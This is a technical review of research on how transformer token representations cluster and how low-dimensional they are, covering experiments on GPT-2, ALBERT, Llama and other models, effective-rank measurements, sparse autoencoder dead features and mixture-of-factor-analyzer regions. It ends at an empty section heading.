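Geshkovski and colleagues supported their theory of tokens on a sphere with a figure from ALBERT-xlarge-v2, whose layers all share the same weights. They took one paragraph from a random Wikipedia article and plotted histograms of the inner products between all pairs of tokens at several layers. The tokens clustered, and more so when the model ran for 48 layers.

However, ALBERT-xlarge normally has only 24 layers. Its layers share weights, so the same layer can be applied another 24 times, but training did not optimize the results of those extra passes. The 48-layer histogram therefore shows where the dynamics lead if they continue, which may differ from what the model does when it processes text. Results from one prompt also can't separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, which requires a comparison with random weights.

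### Experiments on GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT

The forum post *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* (2026) describes such a comparison. The experimenters ran nine prompts through four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of ALBERT, and BERT. Eight prompts were texts of 23 to about 512 tokens, including a Wikipedia article, a passage of Camus in French and some Python code. The ninth was a full stop repeated many times. As controls, they replaced the trained weights of ALBERT-base and GPT-2 large with random weights of the same overall size.

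The table gives the share of token pairs with cosine similarity above 0.9 and, where available, the effective rank of the unscaled token vectors.

| Model | Layers run | Pairs above 0.9 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 12 (normal) | about 0% | – |
| ALBERT-base | extended, up to 48 | about 100% | 1.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | up to 48 | below 30% | above 55 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 (normal) | 87–97% | 1.6 |
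| GPT-2 large | 36 (normal) | 1–16% | 5–55 |
| ALBERT-base, random weights | 3 | 100% | 1.1–1.6 |
| GPT-2 large, random weights | 36 (normal) | about 75% | – |

The two rows for trained ALBERT-base show that almost no pairs of tokens are close at the model's normal depth. The tokens collapse to a single direction only when the model runs beyond that depth.

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium both have many close pairs of tokens at their normal depth, but this does not necessarily mean that attention has pulled the tokens together. The experimenters did not subtract the average token before comparing directions, so a large vector shared by all tokens would make their similarities high even if the rest of each token were unrelated to the others.

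They also looked for separate groups with HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm. About half the tokens belonged to a cluster, and trained models of every size had around 50 clusters. These clusters cannot account for the high similarities in GPT-2 small, which must come mostly from pairs of tokens that don't share a cluster. If half of a 450-token prompt formed 50 clusters of equal size, each would contain four or five tokens, and pairs within a cluster would make up only about 0.4 per cent of all pairs.

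The figure of one half is weak evidence because the experimenters counted as few as two tokens as a cluster, so about half the tokens could qualify by chance. In GPT-2 large, a similar share of tokens fell into clusters when the weights were random, but the trained model had more clusters, with fewer tokens in each and more space between them. These are small, informal studies of older models, and the cluster counts are hard to interpret without a count for random points to compare them with.

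The random controls show that tokens can point the same way without training. The experimenters conclude that the architecture drives tokens together and that training adjusts the weights to counteract this. But a simpler mechanism could produce the same numbers. With random weights, attention connected the tokens more evenly. If every token attends to all the others about equally, the layer adds nearly the same vector to each. Suppose two tokens are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Adding (0, 0, 1) to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5, and adding it again raises it to 0.8. The distance between them stays at 1.41, however, and subtracting the mean would remove the effect.

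The experimenters also tracked the energy that rises steadily when Q, K and V are all the identity. With random weights it generally rose from layer to layer, but in the trained models it fell at some layers for every prompt and every value of β they tried. In GPT-2 large, the tokens on average moved apart through most of the network and came closer again only near the end. These results don't refute the theorem, which assumes identity matrices and leaves out the feed-forward networks, but they do show that the simplest version of the theory describes trained models poorly.

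In the trained GPT-2 large, tokens outside the clusters received almost 90 per cent of the attention after about the seventh layer, although they made up only about half the prompt. This was unexpected because, in the theory, members of a cluster hold together by attending to each other. The experimenters suggest that one special token at a fixed position may receive most of this attention, in which case the figure would be weak evidence about the other unclustered tokens.

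### Alignment with a direction set by the weights

A histogram can show that tokens point in the same direction, but the theory also predicts which direction. Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, tested this prediction in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BERT and ALBERT. They removed the feed-forward networks and rescaled every token to length 1 after each layer. For each layer, they combined the value and output matrices of all heads into one matrix F and measured whether the tokens turned towards its principal eigenvector.

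Once all token vectors are identical, the attention weights no longer matter, because any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector. Each layer then replaces the shared vector x with x + Fx and rescales the result. Before rescaling, this multiplies the component of x along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ by 1 + λ. The component with the largest real eigenvalue therefore grows relative to the others at every layer, provided that its factor 1 + λ is the largest in absolute value. This is the power method, a standard way to compute a matrix's principal eigenvector.

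In ALBERT, where F is the same in every layer, the prediction works well. For ALBERT-large, the principal eigenvalue is real, about 2.07, and larger than the real part of any other eigenvalue. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* reports 1,000 simulations of this model with ten tokens each. The tokens quickly aligned with each other. They moved more slowly towards the eigenvector or its opposite, and had not fully reached it after the model's 24 layers.

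Li and Altafini measure how closely the tokens approach a plane in ALBERT variants whose two leading eigenvalues are a complex pair or almost equal. With a complex pair, the tokens keep rotating within the plane, so they share a two-dimensional linear subspace but don't gather at a point in it. Of the four subspace claims, this one concerns a single shared subspace.

In GPT-2, GPT-Neo and BERT, each layer has its own F. Nearly all layers still tended to turn the tokens towards the principal eigenvector of their own F, but the alignment remained weak because the first two eigenvalues were very close. With eigenvalues of 1.05 and 1.00, for example, one layer would increase the first component relative to the second by only 2.5 per cent, and the next layer would turn the tokens in a different direction. When Li and Altafini changed the last layer so that one eigenvalue was far larger than the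 rest, the alignment became strong, and they could make the tokens point in almost any direction they chose.

This is the best evidence that trained attention weights move tokens as the theory predicts. But it comes from models with their feed-forward networks removed, and only ALBERT shows the effect strongly.

### When token vectors grow or shrink

Two tokens can also move apart while the angle between them shrinks. This matters for the results of Pham and colleagues, who study attention without normalisation or feed-forward networks and give conditions on the weights under which tokens shrink to the origin or grow without limit.

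| Condition | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| QᵀK positive definite, QᵀKV⁻¹ negative definite, both symmetric | All tokens shrink to the origin | Proved |
| QᵀKV⁻¹ symmetric and positive definite | Distances between tokens never decrease | Proved |
| All eigenvalues of V positive, and all tokens start on one side of a suitable hyperplane through the origin | All tokens grow without limit | Proved |
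| Most weights that do not meet the first condition | Tokens usually grow without limit | Simulated |

Pham and colleagues' tests on a 24-layer language model and on GPT-2 matched their theory when they left out normalisation and feed-forward layers. In the complete GPT-2, token lengths and distances grew only in the early layers, then levelled off or fell. They acknowledge that their result does not fully hold when these components are present.

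Pham and colleagues also checked the weights of GPT-2 XL, DistilGPT2 and Llama 2 13B. In all three, about half the eigenvalues of the symmetric parts of QᵀK and QᵀKV⁻¹ were positive. They say this matches the growing regime. However, matrices with eigenvalues of both signs are neither positive nor negative definite, so only the simulated row of the table applies to them. GPT-2 XL with random weights gave almost the same percentages, so training doesn't seem to cause the pattern.

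Growing distances also don't show whether tokens cluster in direction. Plots of GPT-2's later layers show groups of tokens with similar trajectories, with and without the feed-forward networks, but only in two dimensions.

The effect on performance was small. On WikiText-103, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 33.05 for a model constrained to the shrinking regime, 32.37 for an unconstrained model and 32.07 for one constrained to the growing regime. The first model could not have performed almost as well as the others if its tokens had collapsed to one point, so the rest of the network must largely prevent the collapse that attention alone would cause with these weights.

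### Attention can increase the number of dimensions

In a measurement from November 2026, attention made tokens less alike at one stage of processing and feed-forward networks made them more alike, which is the opposite of the usual account.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) studied how 14 language models represent multiple-choice questions. At each layer, Eliasof subtracted the prompt's average token and computed the effective rank from the squared singular values. In all 14 models, the rank fell to a minimum at an intermediate layer, then rose. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came about a tenth of the way through the network.

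Eliasof then measured the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-2.8B before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward network. At the most compressed layers, attention raised the effective rank by an average of 5.4 per cent (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 10.6) and the feed-forward network lowered it by 6.6 per cent (1.7 to 12.9). These intervals are wide, but each effect had the same direction in both models on all three sets of questions.

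This conflicts with the usual account but not with the theorems. Most of them leave out the feed-forward network, and they describe what happens after many layers. More importantly, tokens can move closer together while their effective rank rises. For example, the four points (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1) have an effective rank of 1.25 because most of their spread lies along the first axis. If attention halves the first coordinate of each, four of the six pairs move closer and the other two stay the same distance apart, but the effective rank rises to 1.65. Averaging that acts mainly along the direction with the most spread would have this effect.

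Changes in token length could also explain the opposite contributions that Eliasof measured. The first token of a prompt often becomes enormously long, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the early drop in the spectrum of LLaMA3 8B to what a feed-forward layer adds to that token. Without centring, which changes little here, 200 perpendicular tokens, one of length 20 and the rest of length 1, have an effective rank of 11.0. If attention lengthens the 199 short tokens by 5 per cent, the rank rises to 12.5, even though no token has changed direction.

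Eliasof also repeated the calculation after dividing each centred token by its length, and the minimum inside the network remained in 91 per cent of cases. But this does not rule out an effect of the first token, because centring has already given every other token a component along the first token's direction. With a first token of length 1,000 and 199 perpendicular tokens of length 1, the average has a length of about 5. Subtracting it gives every short token a component of −5 along the long token's direction, so any two short tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. A safer check would leave out the first token or rescale the tokens before subtracting the average.

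Eliasof's results also seem to disagree with the forum experiments about the effect of training. In Pythia-410M, the effective rank was nearly flat across layers before training, and the minimum developed during training. But GPT-2 large already had very similar tokens with random weights. Centring may explain the difference, since it removes any vector that a random layer adds to all tokens. The size of the weights could also matter, because the forum experimenters matched the size of their random weights to trained ones, while an untrained Pythia model has ordinary initial weights, which may change the tokens much less.

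### Attracting and repelling tokens

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, use the language of attraction differently. They call a token an attracting magnet if the tokens that point in a similar direction tend to be long, and a repelling magnet if those tokens tend to be short. They fit a straight line that predicts every token's length from its cosine similarity to the chosen token. The magnet's strength is the share of the variation in length that the line explains.

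They examined 100 paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B. In the early layers, words such as "the" and "was" tended to be repelling magnets, and the correlation between magnet type and word type reached 0.8. In BERT, replacing the strong repelling magnets in the early layers with zero vectors cut part-of-speech tagging accuracy from 91 per cent to below 10 per cent.

The definition of a magnet compares lengths and directions within a single layer and involves no movement, so these magnets are not evidence that tokens attract or repel each other in the sense of the theorems. Some of them could also arise from a vector that all tokens share. Suppose each token is the sum of a part of length a along a shared direction, where a varies between tokens, and a part of length 1 perpendicular to it. A token with a = 1 has length 1.41 and a similarity of 0.71 to the shared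 direction, while a token with a = 3 has length 3.16 and a similarity of 0.95. Longer tokens would therefore point closer to the shared direction, and any token close to that direction would qualify as an attracting magnet.

In models that normalise only the copy of a token vector that enters each layer, a short vector turns further than a long one when a layer adds the same vector to both. Tokens that point the same way as a repelling magnet may therefore change direction more easily in the next layers. Liu and colleagues do not test this possible link to the clustering theory.

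### What may hold off collapse

The simplest reason that trained models do not collapse is that they have too few layers. In ALBERT-base, for example, tokens merge only after extra passes through the same layer. Clusters that would eventually merge can also last for far more layers than any real network has.

Using different weights at each layer also helps keep tokens apart. With random weights, all the tokens in ALBERT became nearly identical within three layers, while in GPT-2 large about a quarter of token pairs stayed below a similarity of 0.9. The forum experimenters attribute this to ALBERT repeatedly pulling tokens towards the same direction, whereas each GPT-2 layer pulls them towards a new one. Li and Altafini's measurements support this for trained weights, because the tokens barely aligned with the principal eigenvector of the product of all the layer matrices. But new directions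 alone don't keep tokens apart, since tokens that are already identical would move together at every layer.

Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, prove a stronger result for attention with random value matrices. As the number of layers grows and each layer's effect shrinks accordingly, the randomness prevents the collapse to a single cluster predicted for fixed weights. Two tokens can instead be drawn toward opposite positions, depending on the dimension and the strength of attention. The result concerns untrained models, and two opposite tokens still lie in a one-dimensional subspace.

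The effect of positional encoding depends on its type. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each token before the first layer, which changes only where the tokens start. Pham and colleagues analyse a version that adds the position vector again at every attention layer, and find that this mainly shifts where the tokens end up. Tokens that would have shrunk to the origin instead approach the negatives of their position vectors, so they remain distinct if those vectors differ.

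Rotary encoding, which many newer models use, makes the attention score of two tokens depend on the distance between their positions. Pham and colleagues study a variant that adds this dependence to an ordinary attention score. In their example, tokens that would have shrunk grew instead. In a trained model without normalisation or feed-forward layers, token lengths and the distances between tokens grew faster than with a fixed position vector. But rotary encoding changes only the attention weights, so it cannot separate tokens once they are all identical, because every weighted average of them is the same.

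By contrast, *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer prompts make attention weights more uniform, which causes tokens to cluster excessively unless the model sharpens its attention to compensate. In the paper's simplified model, the sharpness needed grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so a million-token prompt needs attention about 2.2 times as sharp as a 512-token prompt. Measurements on prompts of up to 512 tokens may therefore underestimate clustering in models given much longer prompts without this correction.

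The most specific explanation involves training. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* presents a model in which attention has fixed weights and only the feed-forward networks learn. Training minimises a loss that depends on the tokens after the last layer, plus a penalty on large weights. The resulting dynamics have three phases:

1. In the first layers, attention gathers the tokens near one of two opposite directions.
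2. Through most of the network the tokens stay there, because moving them would require large weights and bring little benefit.
3. Near the end, the feed-forward networks can drive the tokens out of the cluster in whatever direction lowers the loss.

Tokens leave the cluster late because attention undoes earlier changes. Suppose displaced tokens return to the cluster exponentially, at a rate of 0.5 per layer. At the output, 0.7 per cent of a displacement made ten layers before the end remains, compared with 61 per cent of one made a single layer before the end. Changes to the last few layers therefore help training most. Mathematicians call this pattern a turnpike, after the route of a driver who joins a motorway early and leaves it close to the destination.

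The proofs cover only parts of this account. The lower bound on the escape applies after a single training step, for tokens that start clustered. For fully optimised weights, the theorem bounds how far the tokens can be from the cluster in the middle layers, but it does not guarantee that they leave at the end. Both results assume that every token's motion includes a little random noise and that the attention matrix is symmetric, with positive eigenvalues and a unique largest eigenvalue.

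Measurements on trained models only partly fit the three phases. In all the models that Eliasof examined, the effective rank rises again after the minimum. It is unclear whether attention or the feed-forward network causes this rise, because the published breakdown of their contributions concerns the minimum, where the feed-forward network compresses. In GPT-2 large, the order was nearly the reverse of the prediction, with tokens moving apart through most of the network and coming closer near the end. In the theoretical model, training can produce an escape from collapse, but there is no good evidence yet that trained language models avoid collapse this way.

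### Parallel subspaces remain untested

No one appears to have published a test of whether the tokens of a prompt in a trained model lie on a few parallel hyperplanes. Geshkovski and colleagues checked only the eigenvalue condition their theorem assumes, which two of ALBERT's heads satisfy. They did not report where the tokens of a prompt lie relative to the hyperplanes the theorem predicts for those heads.

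Point clusters are not evidence for parallel subspaces. The members of a point cluster are close together in every direction, while the theorem predicts agreement in only one direction and allows any variation in the others. The roughly 50 clusters in GPT-2 small are also too few for a test in 768 dimensions, where parallel hyperplanes would fit almost any grouping of 50 points.

The alignment that Li and Altafini measured is closer to the theorem, under which the original tokens off the central hyperplane should turn towards one line. But tokens can turn towards a line for many reasons, including the power-method effect, which acts even on a single token and involves no sorting into groups. A direct test would check whether the tokens' coordinates along a direction fixed by the weights gather at two or three values while their other coordinates stay spread out.

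ALBERT is the natural model for this test because it uses the same weights in every layer. The prediction is uncertain even for ALBERT, because the theorem covers a single head, while ALBERT-xlarge adds the outputs of 16 heads, only some of which meet the theorem's condition. The combined matrix F could replace a single head's V, but nobody has proved the hyperplane theorem for that case.

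## Are the outputs of attention confined to one low-dimensional subspace?

In most of the trained models researchers have measured, attention outputs (the vectors that an attention layer adds to the residual stream) spread over fewer dimensions than the residual stream. But in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the outputs still use about 2,500, so calling them "confined to a low-dimensional subspace" is an exaggeration. Even a much smaller shared subspace would not show that attention sorts tokens into groups.

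### What the architecture forces

Each attention head writes into a small subspace with at most as many dimensions as the head itself (128 for a 128-dimensional head), because the output matrix is a linear map and cannot add dimensions. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun et al., 2020) points out that adding heads at a fixed model width makes each head smaller and so less expressive. It proposes setting the head size to the length of the input instead.

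This limit applies to each head separately. Take a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads of 128 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B. Concatenating the results of the 32 heads gives a vector z with 32 × 128 = 4,096 entries, and the attention output is Wz, where W is the 4,096 × 4,096 output matrix. The output of one head can span about 3 per cent of the dimensions, and that of two heads about 6 per cent. All 32 together can span every dimension if W is invertible, as a random matrix almost always is. The architecture therefore does not make the sum low-rank. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) confirms this for trained weights. It adds up the combined value and output matrices of 80 heads in Llama-2-7B and finds that the sum has full rank.

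Even at full rank, the outputs can spread unevenly across directions. If the entries of z are independent with equal variance and W is a random square matrix, the effective rank of the outputs, computed from their singular values, is only about 80 per cent of 4,096, because W stretches some directions much more than others. The output matrix of a feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B maps 14,336 inputs to 4,096 outputs, and a random matrix of that shape would give about 96 per cent. Attention outputs should therefore have a lower effective rank than feed-forward outputs even without training.

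### Dimensional collapse in trained models

The main evidence comes from *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, which measured activations in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and several smaller models. For each type of activation, Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors from English web text, scientific papers and code, or from Chinese text. They removed two of the most common confounds by subtracting the mean and excluding vectors of extreme length.

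In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention outputs had an effective rank of 2,523, or 62 per cent of the full width. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave almost exactly the same figure. About a quarter of the attention outputs' singular values were below 1 per cent of the largest, while the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream had none that small.

Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions matter for predicting text. They replaced the activations with zeros, which raises the model's prediction error, and then restored their principal directions, starting with the strongest. To undo over 99 per cent of the damage, they had to restore:

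- 39.1 per cent of the dimensions for attention outputs
- 95.3 per cent for feed-forward outputs
- 96.9 per cent for the residual stream.

This is stronger evidence than the effective rank because it depends on what the model does with the vectors. But 39.1 per cent of 4,096 dimensions is still about 1,600.

The comparison with the residual stream is less consistent than the one with feed-forward outputs. The table gives effective ranks, as a percentage of model width, for the middle layers of some other models.

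| Model and text | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, English | 67 | 92 | 85 |
| Pythia-2.8B, English | 65 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58 | 87 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 59 | 85 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 44 | 58 | 39 |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention outputs. Attention outputs are therefore not always the most compressed activations in a model, although Wang and colleagues call the low rank of attention outputs universal. A few very strong directions in Qwen3's residual stream might explain the exceptions.

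### Why the heads do not fill the space

Wang and colleagues trace the low rank partly to the output matrix. The variance of the attention output along a unit vector e is the product of two factors. With v = Wᵀe, it equals

|v|² × (variance of z along v)

The first factor is how strongly the output matrix amplifies that direction, and the second is how much the heads' results, z, vary there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest output directions are strong mostly because of variation in z, while the weakest are weak mainly because the output matrix shrinks them.

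Their intuitive explanation is that the heads write into overlapping subspaces. To see how this lowers the effective rank, suppose two heads each write along one line in a plane, and their contributions are independent and equally variable. If the lines are perpendicular, the outputs have an effective rank of 2. If the lines are 20 degrees apart, the effective rank falls to 1.53 because the outputs vary much more in one direction than in the other, although they still span the whole plane.

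Wang and colleagues do not measure the overlap between heads, and other evidence for it is limited. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the subspaces that heads in one layer of a language model read from and write to, and finds weak signs that the write subspaces are less distinct from each other. *Flag Varieties* (2026) finds that the query subspaces of heads in pretrained transformers overlap much more than random ones, and gives a simplified model in which weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours redundant heads. But queries determine where a head attends, so this finding doesn't show that the heads write in similar directions.

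A direct test would compare the write subspaces of all 32 heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) provides a suitable score based on principal angles. For random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of these angles is 128/4,096, or about 0.03. Values clearly above this in trained models would support the explanation.

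### Unused features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation from a few of its learned directions, called features. Wang and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens, and they argue that low-rank activations cause many dead features. Features start training in random directions, many of which lie mostly in dimensions where attention outputs barely vary.

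They trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Dead features | Residual stream: effective rank | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 3,664 | 7% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 3,611 | 46% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 3,634 | 0.3% |

Attention outputs produced more dead features at every layer, and the number was higher where the effective rank was lower. But effective rank cannot be the whole explanation. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23, yet 46 per cent of features died at one layer and 0.3 per cent at the other.

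An experiment gives better evidence than this correlation. When Wang and colleagues started all features inside the space of the 768 strongest directions of the attention output, far fewer died. Starting them in random subspaces made the results worse, so the choice of directions mattered. For a dictionary of a million features, starting in the strongest directions and using a different optimiser together reduced the share of dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent, but many still died without the new optimiser. Wang and colleagues call low rank a key cause, although they say the causal mechanism remains unresolved.

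### Queries, keys, values and the residual stream

Several 2026 papers report low-dimensional structure in other parts of the transformer. Ramasinghe and colleagues found low stable ranks for queries, keys and values in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models and in LLaMA 70B. They call these "attention outputs", although they are what a head uses to compute its output. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) counts the dimensions that hold 90 per cent of the squared size of queries and keys. Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) make the same count in *ReasonCACHE* for each head's value vectors as the model solves school mathematics problems.

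*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines weights instead of activations. It studies the singular values of the product of each head's query and key matrices. *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) measures how much of the residual stream's variance the first 30 principal components explain.

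| Source | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramasinghe and colleagues | Stable rank, LLaMA 70B | Queries and keys 0.1% of the maximum, values 0.5% |
| *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* | Dimensions for 90% of squared size, Qwen3-0.6B | Queries and keys 50–60 of 128 per head |
| Gupta and colleagues | Dimensions for 90% of squared size, last layer of LLaMA-2 7B | Values under half of each head's dimensions, in most heads |
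| Qasim and colleagues | Dimensions for 90% of squared size, query-key weights of three models | 27–33% of head size on average |
| Lee and Vijayan | Variance in 30 principal components, six models | Residual stream 40–90% |

These percentages use different definitions, so we cannot rank them. Suppose that in 4,096 dimensions, 30 directions share half the variance equally and the other 4,066 directions share the rest equally. The same vectors then have:

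- a stable rank of 60, or 1.5 per cent of the maximum
- 80 per cent of the dimensions needed for 90 per cent of the variance
- an effective rank of 3,636, or 89 per cent of the maximum.

This also explains how two seemingly contradictory measurements of the residual stream could both be correct for the same vectors. Lee and Vijayan conclude that the residual stream maps onto a low-dimensional subspace, while Wang and colleagues describe it as close to full rank.

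Lee and Vijayan's prompts also make a low-dimensional result more likely. Each prompt had five example word pairs and a question, for tasks such as naming antonyms or capital cities, and all the prompts used the same markers for questions and answers. Lee and Vijayan also pooled the tokens from all layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and if each layer has a different average vector, those averages alone can span 31 dimensions after centring. Much of what the 30 components explain could therefore be differences between layers.

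The result for value vectors bears more directly on attention outputs, because a head's output is an average of the values in the prompt and so always lies in the space they span. Gupta and colleagues trained additional value vectors and inserted them at every layer, which improved the model's reasoning. About 70 to 90 per cent of the added vectors' length lay outside the main value subspace. Random vectors would give a similar figure. If the subspace fills 40 per cent of a head's dimensions, a random vector has √0.6, or about 77 per cent, of its length outside it. The experiment shows that a head can use more dimensions when it receives suitable values, but not that training favoured the unused directions.

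A direction with little variance may still be essential. Qasim and colleagues reduced the key and value projections of two small models from 64 dimensions to 32, which kept over 95 per cent of the sum of their squared singular values. In one of the models, only 15 per cent of the generated tokens then matched the original output. That figure exaggerates the damage, because one early change can alter every later token, but the predicted probabilities also changed drastically. Wang and colleagues could remove far more dimensions because they chose directions from the attention outputs and tested only one layer. We therefore cannot infer from a low rank alone that a model could do without the remaining directions.

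### One shared subspace is not a clustering

None of these dimension counts can show whether the vectors form groups. Suppose two heads write along the two axes of a plane. If every token receives something from both heads, the outputs might include (2, 1) and (−1, 3) and fill the plane. If each token receives something from only one head, the outputs might include (2, 0) and (0, 3) and lie on two lines. Only the second case is a union of subspaces, but the singular values can be the same in both.

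The outputs of attention would form a union of head subspaces only if a few heads dominated each output and different heads dominated for different tokens. Having separate heads does not guarantee this, because each head's attention weights sum to one for every token, so normally all 32 heads contribute to each output. A head can still contribute almost nothing if it attends to a token with a very small value vector. The first thing to measure is therefore how much of each token's attention output comes from each head.

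The groups need not correspond to heads, so one could also cluster the outputs directly. Suppose the pooled outputs used 2,500 dimensions but each of 50 groups used only 100. That would be strong evidence of several subspaces, provided that random groups of the same size used many more dimensions. The directions should also differ between groups and still fit each group's outputs on new text.

Activations can also contain several subspaces without the tokens clustering into them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that models tracking several independent factors represent them in orthogonal subspaces. For example, a model might store the weather along one axis and the day of the week along another. Every activation then has a component on both axes, so the activations fill the plane instead of forming a separate group along each axis.

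In a three-dimensional projection, Lee and Vijayan do find separate clouds of tokens for questions, answers and separators. But they chose the three directions because, along them, answers could be predicted from questions and separators, and the separators are the same few symbols in every prompt. The clouds show that the models represent a token's role in the prompt, but not whether each role has its own low-dimensional subspace.

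Ramasinghe and colleagues come closest to testing whether different inputs need different subspaces. They trained models whose keys and values had to lie in small subspaces, reducing the keys by 98 per cent and the values by 95 per cent. Perplexity was 22.6 when each chunk of text could rotate the subspace slightly and 26.6 when the subspace was fixed. However, all of the roughly 16,500 tokens in a chunk shared one subspace, and under the paper's formula the rotation could turn a direction by at most about 4 degrees. Their "mixture of subspaces" is therefore a family of nearly identical subspaces, and it does not assign individual tokens within a chunk to different ones.

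## Do activations across many texts form distinct low-dimensional regions?

Activations pooled from many texts gather in areas with recognisable themes, and moving an activation towards the centre of such an area can steer what a language model writes. It is much less certain that these areas are separate and low-dimensional. In the regions that Shafran and colleagues fitted, the local directions account for only about 30 per cent of the variation around the centres, and the fit could look much the same if the activations formed one continuous cloud.

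### Early evidence

Ethayarajh (2019) found that contextual representations, which are token vectors that depend on the surrounding text, were unevenly spread over the available directions in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. A word's vector also changed so much with its context that one fixed vector per word explained, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variance.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that the overall unevenness hides finer structure. They identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (smooth surfaces that may be curved) in models such as BERT. They argued that the vectors are isotropic, meaning they spread evenly in all directions, once this structure is taken into account. *Less is More* (2025) describes this work as part of a first qualitative analysis.

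The later paper *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) grouped contextual vectors with k-means and subtracted each cluster's mean. This made the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, but those of GPT-2 remained far from it. The GPT-2 result contradicts Cai and colleagues, possibly because the two studies measured isotropy differently. Neither study gives much support to the idea of low-dimensional clusters, because a cluster that spreads evenly in all directions uses every dimension.

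### How a mixture of factor analyzers divides an activation

In a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), an activation x in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

As before, μₖ is the region's centre and Wₖ holds its local directions. The entries of z are independent standard normal numbers that determine how far x lies along each direction. ε is noise whose variances, given by Ψ, are the same for every region.

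To divide a given activation into these parts, one estimates z by

ẑ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

Suppose a region in three dimensions has its centre at (10, 0, 0), one local direction (0, 2, 0) and a noise variance of 1. For the activation (10.5, 4, 0), the formula gives ẑ = 8/5 = 1.6. The activation is the sum of the centre, a local offset of (0, 3.2, 0) and a remainder of (0.5, 0.8, 0). The offset is 3.2 instead of 4 because the model treats part of the distance as noise.

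The model assigns activations to regions by probability, and the most probable region isn't always the one with the nearest centre. Suppose a second, equally common region has its centre at (10, 6, 0) and the local direction (0, 0, 2). Its centre is about 2 units from the activation, compared with 4 for the first. The first region still has the higher probability, 0.60 against 0.40, because it stretches towards the activation and the second doesn't.

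Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such models on text from The Pile, a large and varied collection. They used layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, which are about a third and two thirds of the way through each network. For each layer they fitted three models, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. They set the starting centres by running K-means on 4 million sampled activations and started the directions at random values. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions, noise and region sizes together, making the 100 million training activations as probable as possible.

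The fit determines the subspace that a region's ten directions span, but not the individual directions, because rotating them within that subspace doesn't change the probabilities.

### What the regions contain

Some regions are narrow and centre on a single word or pattern, such as the word "in" across different contexts, while others are broad and cover a theme such as films or emotions. In one broad region, moving an activation towards the centre made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. One local direction promoted "fantasy" and "realms", another "television" and "series", and a third "detective" and "espionage". In the narrow region for "National", one direction promoted sports words and another promoted words for political bodies.

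Shafran and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label a sample of regions as broad or narrow and their directions as semantic or syntactic. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions, and most activations seemed to cluster by token type. In Llama, most regions remained broad even with 32,000 regions. Narrow regions tended to have more syntactic variation, and broad regions more semantic variation.

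The labels for regions are more reliable than those for directions. Three people and the language model agreed perfectly on 29 regions. For 58 directions, the people's average agreement was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The directions are also determined only up to a rotation, so a different training run might produce ten directions with different labels for the same subspace.

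Neighbouring regions often shared a theme. For each of 670 regions, Shafran and colleagues examined the three regions with the nearest centres. At least one had the same theme in 61 per cent of cases, at least two in 36 per cent and all three in 20 per cent, so an average of 39 per cent of neighbours shared the theme. If each neighbour matched independently with that probability, all three would match in only 6 per cent of cases. Some themes therefore seem to cover whole neighbourhoods of regions, as we would expect if the regions are parts of larger structures.

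### What the fit shows about dimension and gaps

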